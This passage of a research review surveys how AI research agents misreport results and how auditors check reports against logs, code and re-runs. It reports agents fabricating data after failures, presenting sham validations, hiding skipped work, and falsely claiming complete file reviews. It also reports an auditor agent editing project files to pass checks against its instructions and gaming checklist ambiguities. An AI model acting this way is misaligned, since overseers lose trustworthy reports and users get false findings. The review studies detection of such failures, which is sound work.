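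The benchmark then scores that feature in three ways and averages the results. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is among all the features active on relevant text, compared with a reference feature that experts chose. The selectivity score measures how well the feature separates relevant texts from controls. It equals 100 × (2A − 1), where A is the chance that a relevant text activates the feature more than a control does, and negative values count as zero. For the steering score, the evaluators add the feature's direction to the model's internal state and have GPT-4o rate how much more of the concept appears in the model's answers.

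Ten agents attempted 20 tasks three times each, for 600 scored investigations. Kimi K3 had the best overall score (65.8), followed by Claude Opus 5 (65.4) and Claude Sonnet 5 (65.0). The experts' features scored 85.6. Agents were fairly good at finding a feature that responds to a concept, with a best selectivity score of 92.9 against the experts' 98.9. They were much worse at finding one that makes the model produce the concept, with a best steering score of 31.5 against the experts' 57.8.

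All of these scores depend on the submitted feature, not on the agent's report. Tan and colleagues also replaced failed attempts, such as those that hit tool errors, with new ones. This is sensible for comparing agents' discoveries, but it removes the runs in which an agent might be most likely to make up missing results.

The paper concludes that agents frequently misinterpret their measurements, but it supports this with individual cases and gives no rate. In one case, GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that represents clinical symptoms. It designed good controls and used them to reject several candidates, including one that responded more to a customer's complaint about a damaged product than to a patient's symptoms. Another control described a 55-year-old accountant with his family, habits and allergies, but no symptoms. The feature that GLM-5.2 finally chose had an activation of 70.25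 on this text, which GLM-5.2 called negligible in its report. The feature seems to respond to the format of a medical record. When the evaluators steered the model with it and asked the model to introduce itself, the model wrote the medical history of a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

GLM-5.2 did not fabricate this result, because it ran the control and received the output. How to classify the error depends on the exact wording of its report, which Tan and colleagues paraphrase. If the report printed 70.25 beside the word "negligible", GLM-5.2 reported the result accurately but judged it badly, and a reader could object. If the report gave only the word, GLM-5.2 was claiming that the feature hardly responded to the control, which is a contradicted result.

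In the other case, Claude Opus 5 was looking for a Portuguese feature. It wrote a short passage about going to a bakery and translated it into Spanish and English. The feature it submitted had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. Kimi K3 found a better feature, which scored 26.33 on a Portuguese passage and zero on its English translation. Claude's choice earned 13.9 points overall, and steering with it never made the model answer in Portuguese.

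The choice had some support in the benchmark's own texts, where the feature responded more strongly to five of the eight Portuguese sentences than to any of the twelve controls. But in Claude's direct comparison, the feature responded more strongly to the English passage than to the Portuguese one, and Claude submitted it anyway. A feature number is not an experimental claim, so on the evidence in the paper, Claude drew a wrong inference from a correct measurement, which is not one of the four kinds of mismatch. If Claude's report said that the feature responded more strongly to the Portuguese passage, that would be a contradicted result, but the paper does not quote the report.

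The same model, Claude Opus 5, could also interpret controls correctly. While searching for a cat feature, it found a candidate that responded to sentences about cats, then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The candidate responded to those too, so the model correctly concluded that the candidate detected the letters "cat", and rejected it.

One result in the benchmark cannot be checked from the log. GPT-5.6 Sol, also searching for a Portuguese feature, requested the 500 most active features on each of 36 texts. It later reported that one feature had appeared in nine of the twelve lists for Portuguese texts. The log contains the request but not the response, which the software had moved elsewhere. An auditor should record this claim as unverifiable rather than fabricated, especially since Sol measured the same feature directly in later calls whose outputs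 are still available.

### Invented data at an interpretability company

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, from 2025, is the company's own account of using agents daily for several months of interpretability research. It is the only source here that describes an interpretability agent making up data after a failure. Goodfire's agent, Scribe, writes and runs code in notebooks that store the code alongside its output. In one of its successes, Scribe was given a model of DNA and an open-ended request for interesting features, and it rediscovered a feature that Goodfire and its collaborators had already described in a paper.

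Goodfire also found that its agents were biased towards optimism, and describes three habits. In the first, which it calls "shortcutting", an agent might generate synthetic data and carry on when a bug blocked the final result. In its example, an agent that can't download the requested dataset decides to draw a figure of the trend it expects to find.

If the agent's report presents that figure as a measurement, the result is fabricated, because the agent never ran the experiment on the requested data. The plotted numbers still appear in the log because the agent's code produced them, so a check that only looked for matching numbers would pass the figure. An auditor would have to read the code to see where the data came from. If the report labels the figure as synthetic, the claim is accurate but not very useful. Goodfire quotes the agent's reasoning but does not say how often such figures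 reached a final report without a label.

The second habit Goodfire describes is "p-hacking". The term usually means searching or selecting data until something looks significant, but Goodfire uses it for describing a negative result in positive terms. In one example, an agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 when half the cases are positive. The number may be accurate, but the wording is misleading. In another example, an agent's write-up emphasised the one input in a hundred that showed the hoped-for effect. This is selective reporting if the write-up omits the other 99, and a contradicted result if it claims the effect was general across the inputs tested.

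The third is "eureka"-ing, or mistaking a bug for a breakthrough. An agent makes an error that produces 100% accuracy and believes the result. Its report then matches the log, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

Goodfire doesn't say how many runs it reviewed or how many went wrong, and people tend to remember the striking failures. The models it mentions, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are also old by now. Goodfire expected many of these habits to fade as models improved, and meanwhile used other agents as critics. Its account shows that interpretability agents have replaced missing results with invented ones in real work, but we can't use it to estimate how often agents do so today.

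### The missing count

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did ask judges about fabrication. They compared how well three systems could reproduce claims from 16 interpretability papers. Each system received only the claim and had to design and run its own experiments. Three human experts and two language models rated the work on criteria that included whether every reported result could be traced to a real experimental file and whether the conclusions were free of fabrication.

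The paper combines those two criteria into a single score for "result analysis", which also covers statistical rigour and whether the system's interpretation agreed with the original paper or plausibly explained the difference. Human experts gave Mechanist, the researchers' own system, 86.5% on this score. A system could lose the other 13.5 points entirely through weak statistics, so they don't measure how often it fabricated results. Another score, for execution, combines the accuracy of written conclusions with the proper use of models and data. Mechanist got 92.2% for execution, and Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist across the four areas the experts rated.

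In the one substitution that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the task required a steering method called Recursive Feature Machines, and Claude Code used Contrastive Activation Addition instead. They don't quote Claude Code's report, and the label again depends on what it contained. If Claude Code named the method it used and mentioned the change, the report was accurate. If it gave the result without mentioning that the requested method was missing, the report contained an undisclosed omission. If it claimed to have used Recursive Feature Machines, the report contained a fabricated result.

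Other researchers had suitable material but were studying something else. Someone could compare, line by line, the evidence summaries from Haklay and colleagues' agent with its tool outputs.

The gap extends beyond interpretability. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study of research agents that had checked integrity verdicts on individual claims against labels from blinded human raters. They noted that most existing evidence comes from expert review or a single judge model, and that researchers who validated those judgements did so for whole submissions. Such validation can miss errors about individual claims, because a judge can correctly call a report unreliable but be wrong about which of its sentences are false.

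## An audit of thirty interpretability projects that re-ran their code

One way to check an agent's report is to re-run its experiments and see whether the results match. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 interpretability projects. The auditor, MechEvalAgent, is itself a language-model agent that runs in Claude Code. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on an early version, said the motive was that agents could already carry out interpretability research when asked, and the bottleneck was now reviewing and trusting their work.

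An agent produced 20 of the projects, and people produced the other ten:

- **Ten replications.** The agent received the goal and hypothesis of an established study and had to plan and run its own experiments. One was the "Mary and John" circuit. Another was the circuit that completes "Chief Executive Officer" with "CEO".
- **Ten open-ended projects.** The agent received a question with no known answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm or recognises a question it can't answer.
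- **Ten human projects.** These were the public code repositories of interpretability researchers.

### How the audit works

For each project, MechEvalAgent receives the plan, the code and data, a walkthrough for running the code, and the final report. For the research agent's projects, it also receives the original instructions. Most of the human projects had no plan file, so Bai and colleagues took the goals, methods and claims from the accompanying papers. The research agent was built on Goodfire's Scribe, whose notebooks keep the original outputs, so MechEvalAgent could compare a report with both those outputs and a fresh run.

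The audit consists of 23 yes-or-no checks in three groups. Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carries out the plan, and whether the agent did what it was asked. Reproducibility covers whether the code runs, computes what it should, and gives the same results when re-run. Generalizability covers whether the finding or method carries over to a new model, new data or a similar task. The bar for generalizability is low, since one successful example is enough and the auditor gets up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset.

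A separate agent re-runs the code in a fresh session. It gets the plan and the code but not the report, because it might otherwise copy the conclusions or work backwards from the published numbers. It writes up its own results, and another agent compares that write-up with the report. The numbers must agree to within 5%.

MechEvalAgent audited each project three times, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. Three of the paper's authors also assessed the projects by hand with the same checklists and re-ran the code, which took an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's.

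### Misleading reports

In the "Mary and John" replication, the agent wrote that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its own test of the circuit had returned −4.2%. This figure is the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the whole model's preference. A circuit that fully reproduced the model's preference would score about 100%, and a useless one about zero. The negative score means that this circuit slightly favoured the wrong name on average.

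The agent ran the test and the log contains the result, so "strongly supports" is a wrong inference, not a fabricated result. Bai and colleagues say the conclusion contradicts the reported evidence, which suggests the report included the figure and a careful reader could have objected. If the report left the figure out, that was selective reporting. They suspect the agent was repeating a published conclusion it remembered from training.

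In the project on unanswerable questions, the agent also drew a wrong inference from a real measurement. It claimed that its circuit was important, but ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. Ablating a circuit that the model depends on should have a larger effect than a random ablation. A sentence such as "ablation confirmed the circuit's importance" would be a contradicted result, but Bai and colleagues do not quote the agent's wording.

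In the "CEO" replication, the agent judged its circuit by a correlation based on the model's output scores, and reported 0.66. The re-run gave 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three audits. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, although its instructions called for the full dataset. The report didn't mention this, which makes it an undisclosed omission. The reported number was accurate for those 20 examples, and the full dataset gave a better result, so the shortcut saved time but didn't improve the reported result. The human assessor found no problem. The limit of 20 is written in the code, so it could have been found without a re-run, but the discrepancy gave the auditor a reason to look.

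The human assessors caught one error that MechEvalAgent missed. A project on multilingual instructions reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as though it were an average over the whole task, but the value came from the translation part alone. Re-running the code could easily fail to reveal this misattribution, because it would return +0.13 again.

The pilot also found results that were fabricated in the strict sense. Besides the claimed ablations that were missing from the code, Tan's talk describes agents that claimed a causal validation after using a check that was not causal. In another example, from a "Mary and John" type of problem, the agent's "validation" did not use the model and only checked whether each component was on a list the agent had been given. A report that presents this check as a test of the circuit contains a fabricated result.

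Tan does not say how often this happened. *MechEvalAgent*, the 2025 blog post on the same pilot, covers only three projects, one of them done by humans. The 2026 paper lists the sham validation among the failures that someone reading only the report would miss, but it doesn't say how many such claims there were either.

One paper by human researchers, on removing concepts from language models, reported probing experiments and attacks on the edited model, but its public repository contained no code for either. The researchers may well have run both and not uploaded the scripts. If the same code were missing from an agent's complete log, the results would be fabricated, because a complete log includes everything the agent ran.

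In the project on uncertainty, the audit also cleared the agent of the human assessor's objection that it had switched to another model, GPT-2 Medium, without justification. MechEvalAgent found a line in the code that made the switch only if the original model failed to load.

### What the failure rates measure

The table gives the share of all 30 projects that failed some of the checks. The last column gives results for a stripped-down evaluator that saw only the final report.

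| Check | Failed in the full audit | Failed by the report-only evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions match the recorded results | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| A plan exists and the code carries out every step | 23.3% | 0% |
| Effects are clearly larger than trivial | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Key choices and conclusions have a stated justification | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Main results come with error bars or significance tests | 80.0% | 83.3% |
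| Code runs without error | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Code computes what it is supposed to compute | 66.7% | 0% |
| Code is free of needless repetition | 63.3% | 16.7% |
| Re-run numbers match the report to within 5% | 36.7% | Not asked |
| Re-run reaches the same conclusions | 3.3% | Not asked |

The two figures of 23.3%, each representing seven projects, count failures on checks that cover much more than fabrication, so they are not fabrication rates. An agent that skips a planned step and openly says so still fails the check on the plan, as does the human repository with the missing scripts. An agent that picks a threshold without explaining why fails the check on justification, even if every number in its report is accurate. The checks can also miss misreporting, because an agent could carry out every step of its plan, justify every choice and then misreport a result.

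The audit's closest measure of contradicted results is its check on whether conclusions match the recorded results. Only one project failed it, evidently the "Mary and John" replication, whose published checklist shows the failure. That project's error was a wrong inference rather than a misreported result. The check covers conclusions, not every number in the report, and the auditor missed the misattributed +0.13. Even if this were the right measure, one failure among the 20 agent projects would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

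More than 90% of projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a project could fail for minor problems, such as copying a block of code instead of writing a reusable function. Many of the crashes in the agent's projects came early, and the agent fixed them in the next block of code. Eighty percent of projects failed on coherence, but missing error bars and significance tests could account for all of these failures. None of the 20 agent projects passed the check for error bars and significance tests, while six of the ten human projects did. Across all the checks, human projects passed 78.9% and the agent's projects about 75%, so most of what the audit measures is not specific to agents.

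In 11 projects, at least one number in the re-run differed from the report by more than 5%, but the conclusions changed in only one project. Misreporting can cause a difference of that size, but so can random sampling, an undocumented choice such as the 20 examples, or a mistake by the replicator.

Requiring a project to pass all three audits also raises the failure rates. If each audit independently had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound project, the rule would fail about 14% of sound projects (1 − 0.95³). Bai and colleagues also tried a majority vote, which passed more projects overall and raised agreement with the human assessors to 89.4%.

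### Agreement with human experts

To find out what access to the code contributes, Bai and colleagues compared three versions of the auditor with the human assessors. One had full access, another could read everything but run nothing, and the third saw only the report.

| Version | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Reads the code but can't run it | Not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
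| Sees only the report | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

Both limited versions agreed poorly with the full audit on reproducibility and generalizability, mainly because they failed too many projects. An evaluator that can't run code can't reliably tell whether results are stable across runs, and this one usually assumed that they weren't. The low agreement confirms that such questions need a re-run. This doesn't mean that re-running uncovers more false claims, since the full audit passed most of these projects.

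On coherence, which matters most for misreporting, the full audit compares documents, code and stored outputs without running any code. The report-only version is worse than its agreement rate suggests (84.7%, against 89.3% for the full audit). It passed every project on the plan check, where the full audit found seven failures. Agreement can still be high because most projects pass most checks. A reviewer who read nothing, failed every project on statistics and passed every project on the other four consistency checks would match MechEvalAgent's own verdicts 84.7% of the time (127 of 150).

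Bai and colleagues also counted individual issues. The human assessors found 87, of which MechEvalAgent found 67 and missed 20. It raised another 51 that the humans had not. The paper's charts imply different totals (69 shared, 17 missed and 68 extra), and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Not all of the extra issues are important. Most concern reproducibility, and the human assessors agreed with MechEvalAgent on the check for repeated code in only 30% to 40% of projects. But the discrepancy in the "CEO" replication was a real problem that a human had missed. The assessors rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they had helped to build the system.

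### Weaknesses of the auditor

Only one human assessed each project, so there is no way to know how often two experts would have agreed. An agreement of 80% might be close to the best possible or well short of it. All of the automated audits also relied on Claude Code. Bai and colleagues describe the re-run as the same model working in a fresh session. A model that misunderstands a metric once may misunderstand it the same way again, producing matching numbers that are both wrong.

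MechEvalAgent also had some of the faults it was checking for. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files, tracked changes with version control and wrote stricter prompts, which nearly solved the problem. They also found that it used ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving negative verdicts.

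MechEvalAgent had a related fault that is more damaging to a re-execution audit. It was told to copy the original code exactly and run it again, but it sometimes ran only certain functions or changed the copy without saying so. If the copy differs from the original, its results don't confirm or refute the report. Someone would have to check MechEvalAgent's log as well as the log of the agent it was auditing. Tan conceded in his talk that the team did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent.

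The *MechEvalAgent* blog post argued that a fabricated experiment could not easily pass all these checks. That may be true of a reported ablation that has no code. To test the claim, researchers would have to insert false claims into otherwise accurate reports and count how many the auditor caught. The 2026 paper doesn't do this.

### What a re-run can establish

A re-run shows what the code does now, but an experimental claim is about what happened when the agent ran it. If the code samples prompts at random, a re-run may give a different number even though the agent reported its result honestly. A re-run can also match a fabricated result, if the agent wrote the code for an ablation, never ran it and guessed correctly. Auditors can tell only from the log whether the original experiment took place.

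Logs may also be a better place than re-runs to look for contradicted results. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) audited 144 papers written wholly or mainly by AI, claim by claim. Its auditor first reads the paper, the code and any stored outputs, and runs code only for claims that reading can't settle. It found 206 claims whose reported results conflicted with the evidence. In 85.9% of these, the stored logs or files contradicted the paper, and in 10.2% a re-run did. Checking stored outputs first favours the logs, but most of the conflicts could still be caught without running any code.

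Some invented results reproduce when the code is re-run. One paper in the sample reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of trials that reached the goal, but its evaluation script never checked whether any trial had. The script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85, so a re-run would also give about 85%. Chen and colleagues found 1,174 claims where the code did not carry out the experiment the paper described, and in 44.6% of them, simulated or hard-coded values replaced part of the experiment. An auditor has to read the code to catch such results, as with the synthetic figure in Goodfire's example.

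Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Execution* that working code is weak evidence of a faithful experiment. Their system tried to reproduce machine-learning research in 30 runs and had an execution rate of 93%, but 17 runs had at least one fault that this rate did not reveal. In 16, the agent did not complete the experiments, and in six it changed the protocol without saying so, for example by training for less time. A few faults were trivial, such as storing a correct number under the wrong name. In one run, the part of a system that generates answers failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a simple text lookup, which matched the expected scores without any training.

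Yu and colleagues then removed parts of their own auditing system. The average quality score fell from 44.2 by only 0.7 points without the comparison of reproduced numbers with published ones, but by 5.5 points without the check on whether the experiment's logic still matched the paper. These scores rate the finished reproductions, so they are only indirect evidence about catching false claims, but they support the same conclusion as the lookup case.

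Chen and colleagues' auditor could not verify 28.8% of claims because code was missing, the evidence was incomplete or an experiment would have taken too long. In a sample of 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 problems it flagged. The experts did not search the papers for errors the auditor had missed, so its verdicts are a good guide to whether a flagged claim is false but not to how many false claims remain.

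Better records would help auditors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of them release their code but only 38% release random seeds and execution traces. A seed fixes the random choices in an experiment so a second run can repeat them. Without it, an auditor who gets 0.72 where the report has 0.66 may be unable to tell a misreported number from ordinary variation. The trace is the only record of what the agent originally got.

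## Checking each claim in a report against the log

In a transcript-versus-report audit, the auditor looks for the tool output behind each experimental claim, without rerunning anything. The audit addresses what happened when the agent did the work, which a rerun leaves open. Researchers have tested its steps on coding agents and on agents that write research papers, but apparently not on interpretability agents.

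### From a sentence to a verdict

The audit has six steps:

1. Extract the experimental claims. For each one, note the experiment, component, prompts, metric, statistic (such as a mean or a maximum), value and direction.
2. Index the log by listing every tool call with its arguments, its output and whether it finished.
3. Find the calls that could have produced the claimed result.
4. Compare the reported value with the output, then compare everything else noted in step 1.
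5. Return one of four verdicts: supported, contradicted, no source found or undecidable.
6. Compare the original request with the log and the report, to find requested work that the agent skipped without saying so.

*Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that keeps a similar record of each claim in an agent-written paper, including where the claim appears. The system then runs the code, which a log-only audit does not do. For the indexing and searching steps, *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns an agent's session into a graph that links claims to the actions, files and checks that support them.

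The call that counts as a source depends on the claim. An ablation call in the log is enough to support "I ablated the head", but "the head is necessary for the task" requires an experiment that tested whether the head is necessary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating these two cases differently because, in the sessions they coded by hand, the action that should have verified an outcome often seemed to be missing.

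The four verdicts correspond to the earlier labels as follows.

| Verdict | What the auditor found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A call whose output and context both match the claim | None |
| Contradicted | The named experiment, with a different outcome | Contradicted, or misattributed if the reported number belongs to something else in the log |
| No source found | Nothing that could have produced the claim | Fabricated, once the auditor has ruled out unlogged work |
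| Undecidable | A gap in the log where the source might have been | None until someone fills the gap |

### One patching claim

The invented report about countries and capitals presented a standard deviation as an average patching effect. Suppose it gave numbers to three decimal places and included the sentence "Patching head 9.4 on 20 prompts lowered the probability of the right capital by 0.091 on average." (Head 9.4 is head 4 in layer 9.) Searching the log for 0.091 leads to call 7.

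| Item | Report | Call 7 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Activation patching | Activation patching | Yes |
| Component | Head 9.4 | Head 9.4 | Yes |
| Prompts | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Metric | Probability of the right capital | Probability of the right capital | Yes |
| Direction | Fall | Fall | Yes |
| What 0.091 is | The mean | The standard deviation; the mean is 0.021 | No |

The verdict is "contradicted", because the log holds the mean and it is 0.021. The label is "misattributed", because 0.091 belongs to another statistic.

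The claim would be supported if call 7 had returned a mean fall of 0.091, and the auditor would find no source for it if the log had no patching call for this head. The claim would be undecidable if the log showed the call but the software had stored its output elsewhere, as happened with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's searches in SAEScientist-Bench.

Patching claims are harder to check because the reported effect is often a difference that the agent calculated itself. For example, the tool may return a probability of 0.634 before patching and 0.543 after, and the report may give the effect as 0.091, a number that does not appear in the log. An auditor should try such subtractions, but only between numbers from the same experiment. A log with 200 numbers has 19,900 pairs, and their differences would match most three-decimal values by chance.

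### Finding the source of a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares value and context automatically, and tested it against human labels. They used 18 papers by agents in the Into the Unknown benchmark and the result files each agent had saved. Annotators labelled 256 numbers, of which 211 were reported results and 45 were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the results to the right source, found 47 only under a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and found no source for the other six.

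Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the files but were misattributed. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the checker had certified, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The other six had no source in the files, but this doesn't prove they were fabricated, because agents don't save every number they compute.

These labels are fairly reliable. A second annotator, working blind on 48 of the numbers, chose the same label for 94% of them, although this was after the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

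The simplest automatic test is to search the files for the reported value. A number u in a file matches a reported number v with d decimal places if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749. This search found every traceable number, but it also accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. Nearly all of the unsupported numbers it accepted were misattributed. For example, if an agent reports a baseline's score as its own method's, the number will always pass because it is in the files.

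The checker therefore also compares words. It collects the set C of content words around the reported number, or from the row, column and caption if the number is in a table. For each matching number in the files, it collects the set E of words in that number's label, line and file path. Only machine-written result files count, since an agent's own prose or code is not evidence that an experiment produced a number. The context score is

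s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with almost everything. The checker keeps the highest score, S, among the matching entries.

A high score can still arise by chance in a file full of similar numbers, so the checker repeats the search with decoys. These are false values made by moving the reported number's last digit up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker then computes

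p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / (1 + number of decoys)

With ten decoys, the smallest possible p is 1/11, or about 0.09. The checker certifies a number only if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, so the real number has to beat every decoy.

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match in its files was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. In another, an agent reported 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just below the threshold. The human annotators also judged the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

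The table below shows how adding the two tests to the search for the value affected the 211 labelled results. The last column gives the share of a separate set of false values that each rule accepted.

| Rule | Accepted | Of which traceable | False values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 87.4% |
| Value and context score, ignoring bulk data | 103 | 95 | 18.9% |
| Value, context score and decoys | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

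The full checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%). The context score accounted for nearly all of the reduction in misattributed numbers. The decoys removed only one more misattributed number, along with 17 traceable ones, but they sharply reduced the chance of certifying a value that doesn't exist, which matters more in an audit for fabricated results.

However, the checker would fail on the invented patching claim. Suppose the report's sentence has six content words (patching, head, prompts, probability, capital, average) and the label on 0.091 has four (patching, head, probability, std). They share three words out of seven, so the score is 3/(√7 × √6), or about 0.46. If no decoy value occurs in the log, the checker certifies the claim. The formula only counts shared words, and the mismatch between "average" and "std" barely lowers the score, so someone still has to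 compare the statistics.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

In exchange for this precision, the checker certifies few numbers. In the eight papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held back for a final test, it certified 23% of all results and about a third of the traceable ones. About two-thirds of correctly reported numbers therefore went uncertified.

Of the 31 results from those papers that the checker did not certify, human annotators traced 19 to the right source. After adjusting for sampling, the share was 57%, compared with 72% for the earlier papers. Reading "not certified" as "false" would therefore have been wrong more often than right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker missed. In 13 cases, it found the right entry but the score was slightly too low, often because the sentence reported several numbers. In six, decoys scored equally well,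 and in 18, some other entry scored highest.

Interpretability logs would probably make this worse. The checker ignores lists of more than 20 numbers, on the assumption that reported results rarely come from raw data. Patching each head of GPT-2 small in turn gives 144 numbers. If the agent saves them as one list, the checker will usually find no source for an effect quoted from that list. If the agent labels each number separately, neighbouring heads will have almost identical labels, so decoys may score as well as the real value.

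A language model can recover many of the missed claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed. The checker accepted seven unsupported numbers. The two methods work best together. On 129 results not used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. The researchers suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

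Judge models are less dependable when they grade whole papers. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed six of 30 papers on integrity, while Claude Opus 5.5, with the same instructions and grading code, passed 12. The difference is systematic, because each judge agreed with itself on at least 93% of criteria when regrading a paper, but the two agreed with each other on only 82%. Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

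A judge may also check too few numbers. The official judge used only about 2.4 criteria per paper to trace numbers. It rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus's papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reported its main results correctly and was less careful elsewhere. They treat this as a hypothesis because some of the uncertified numbers they read could be traced.

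### Claims about work done

Many experimental claims contain no number to compare with the log. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes checking one generated article's scores and parameters against the source data. The check found no substantive mismatch, but the paper does not treat it as a substitute for auditing the article's claims.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. It found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a false or unsupported statement about the work, in 162 reports (37.24%). The category also covers fixes that work only under some conditions and unproven explanations of bugs, so this figure is not a fabrication rate.

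Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated the results of work the agent had actually done, 13.3% misreported an observation and 8.3% attributed evidence to the wrong source, object or version. Misattribution is much rarer here than in the labelled papers, possibly because the sample from those papers contains only numbers and this one contains only errors that a user noticed.

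One of the misreported observations came from a tool that checks code for faults. The agent filtered the tool's output down to one line, with counts of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), then reported "All clean". The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error. An interpretability agent could make the same mistake with an ablation script that finishes without an error message but also without printing an effect.

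The researchers then built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to look for the kinds of error they had catalogued. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The test left out claims that human annotators couldn't resolve, so an auditor in practice would face harder cases.

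Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test a narrower claim, that an agent has read everything it was asked to review. Its five tasks are file reviews, not interpretability experiments: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a review of 240 mathematical proofs and a sprint plan based on 519 documents. The files for each task fit within the context window of every proprietary model in the study, so those models could have read them all.

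Software first computes coverage from the tool calls and their outputs. It counts a whole file as touched if the agent received at least one line that appears in no other file. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the coverage measurement, the agent's final response and any saved report, but not the log. For each incomplete review, the judge decides whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read everything.

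Twelve models produced 1,140 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | n/a |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, but the agent claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if the agent hid or denied the omission. By this definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs had misleading reports, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These were about 55% of all runs.

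In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In a file review, this is equivalent to fabricating a result. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote, accurately, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had read some part of only 136 and did not disclose that it had skipped the other 85.

False claims of a complete review hid defects that the agents had missed. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that made these claims missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that missed even more (76.8%) had at least told users their review was incomplete.

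The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were over whether an agent had claimed complete coverage or only failed to mention a gap, and both count as misleading.

Several agents delegated reading to subagents, whose records the software stored separately. Smyth and colleagues had to merge these records into the log before computing coverage, because without them an auditor could call an honest claim false.

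They also ran 600 reviews in which agents had to use subagents and 600 in which they could not. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but raised the share of these that were misleading, meaning they came without a warning, from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reviews still fell, from 276 to 183.

The rates are weak evidence of how often interpretability agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce overclaiming, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The method carries over more easily. If an agent reports that it patched every head on all 20 prompts, software can count the heads and prompts in the patching calls, and a judge only has to decide what the report claims.

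### How much a reviewer gains from the log

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured what a reviewer gains from seeing more than the finished paper. They looked for four methodological flaws in projects by two systems that run experiments and write papers. The flaws were choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data into training, misusing metrics, and choosing which results to report based on their test scores. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, review them.

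| Measure | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
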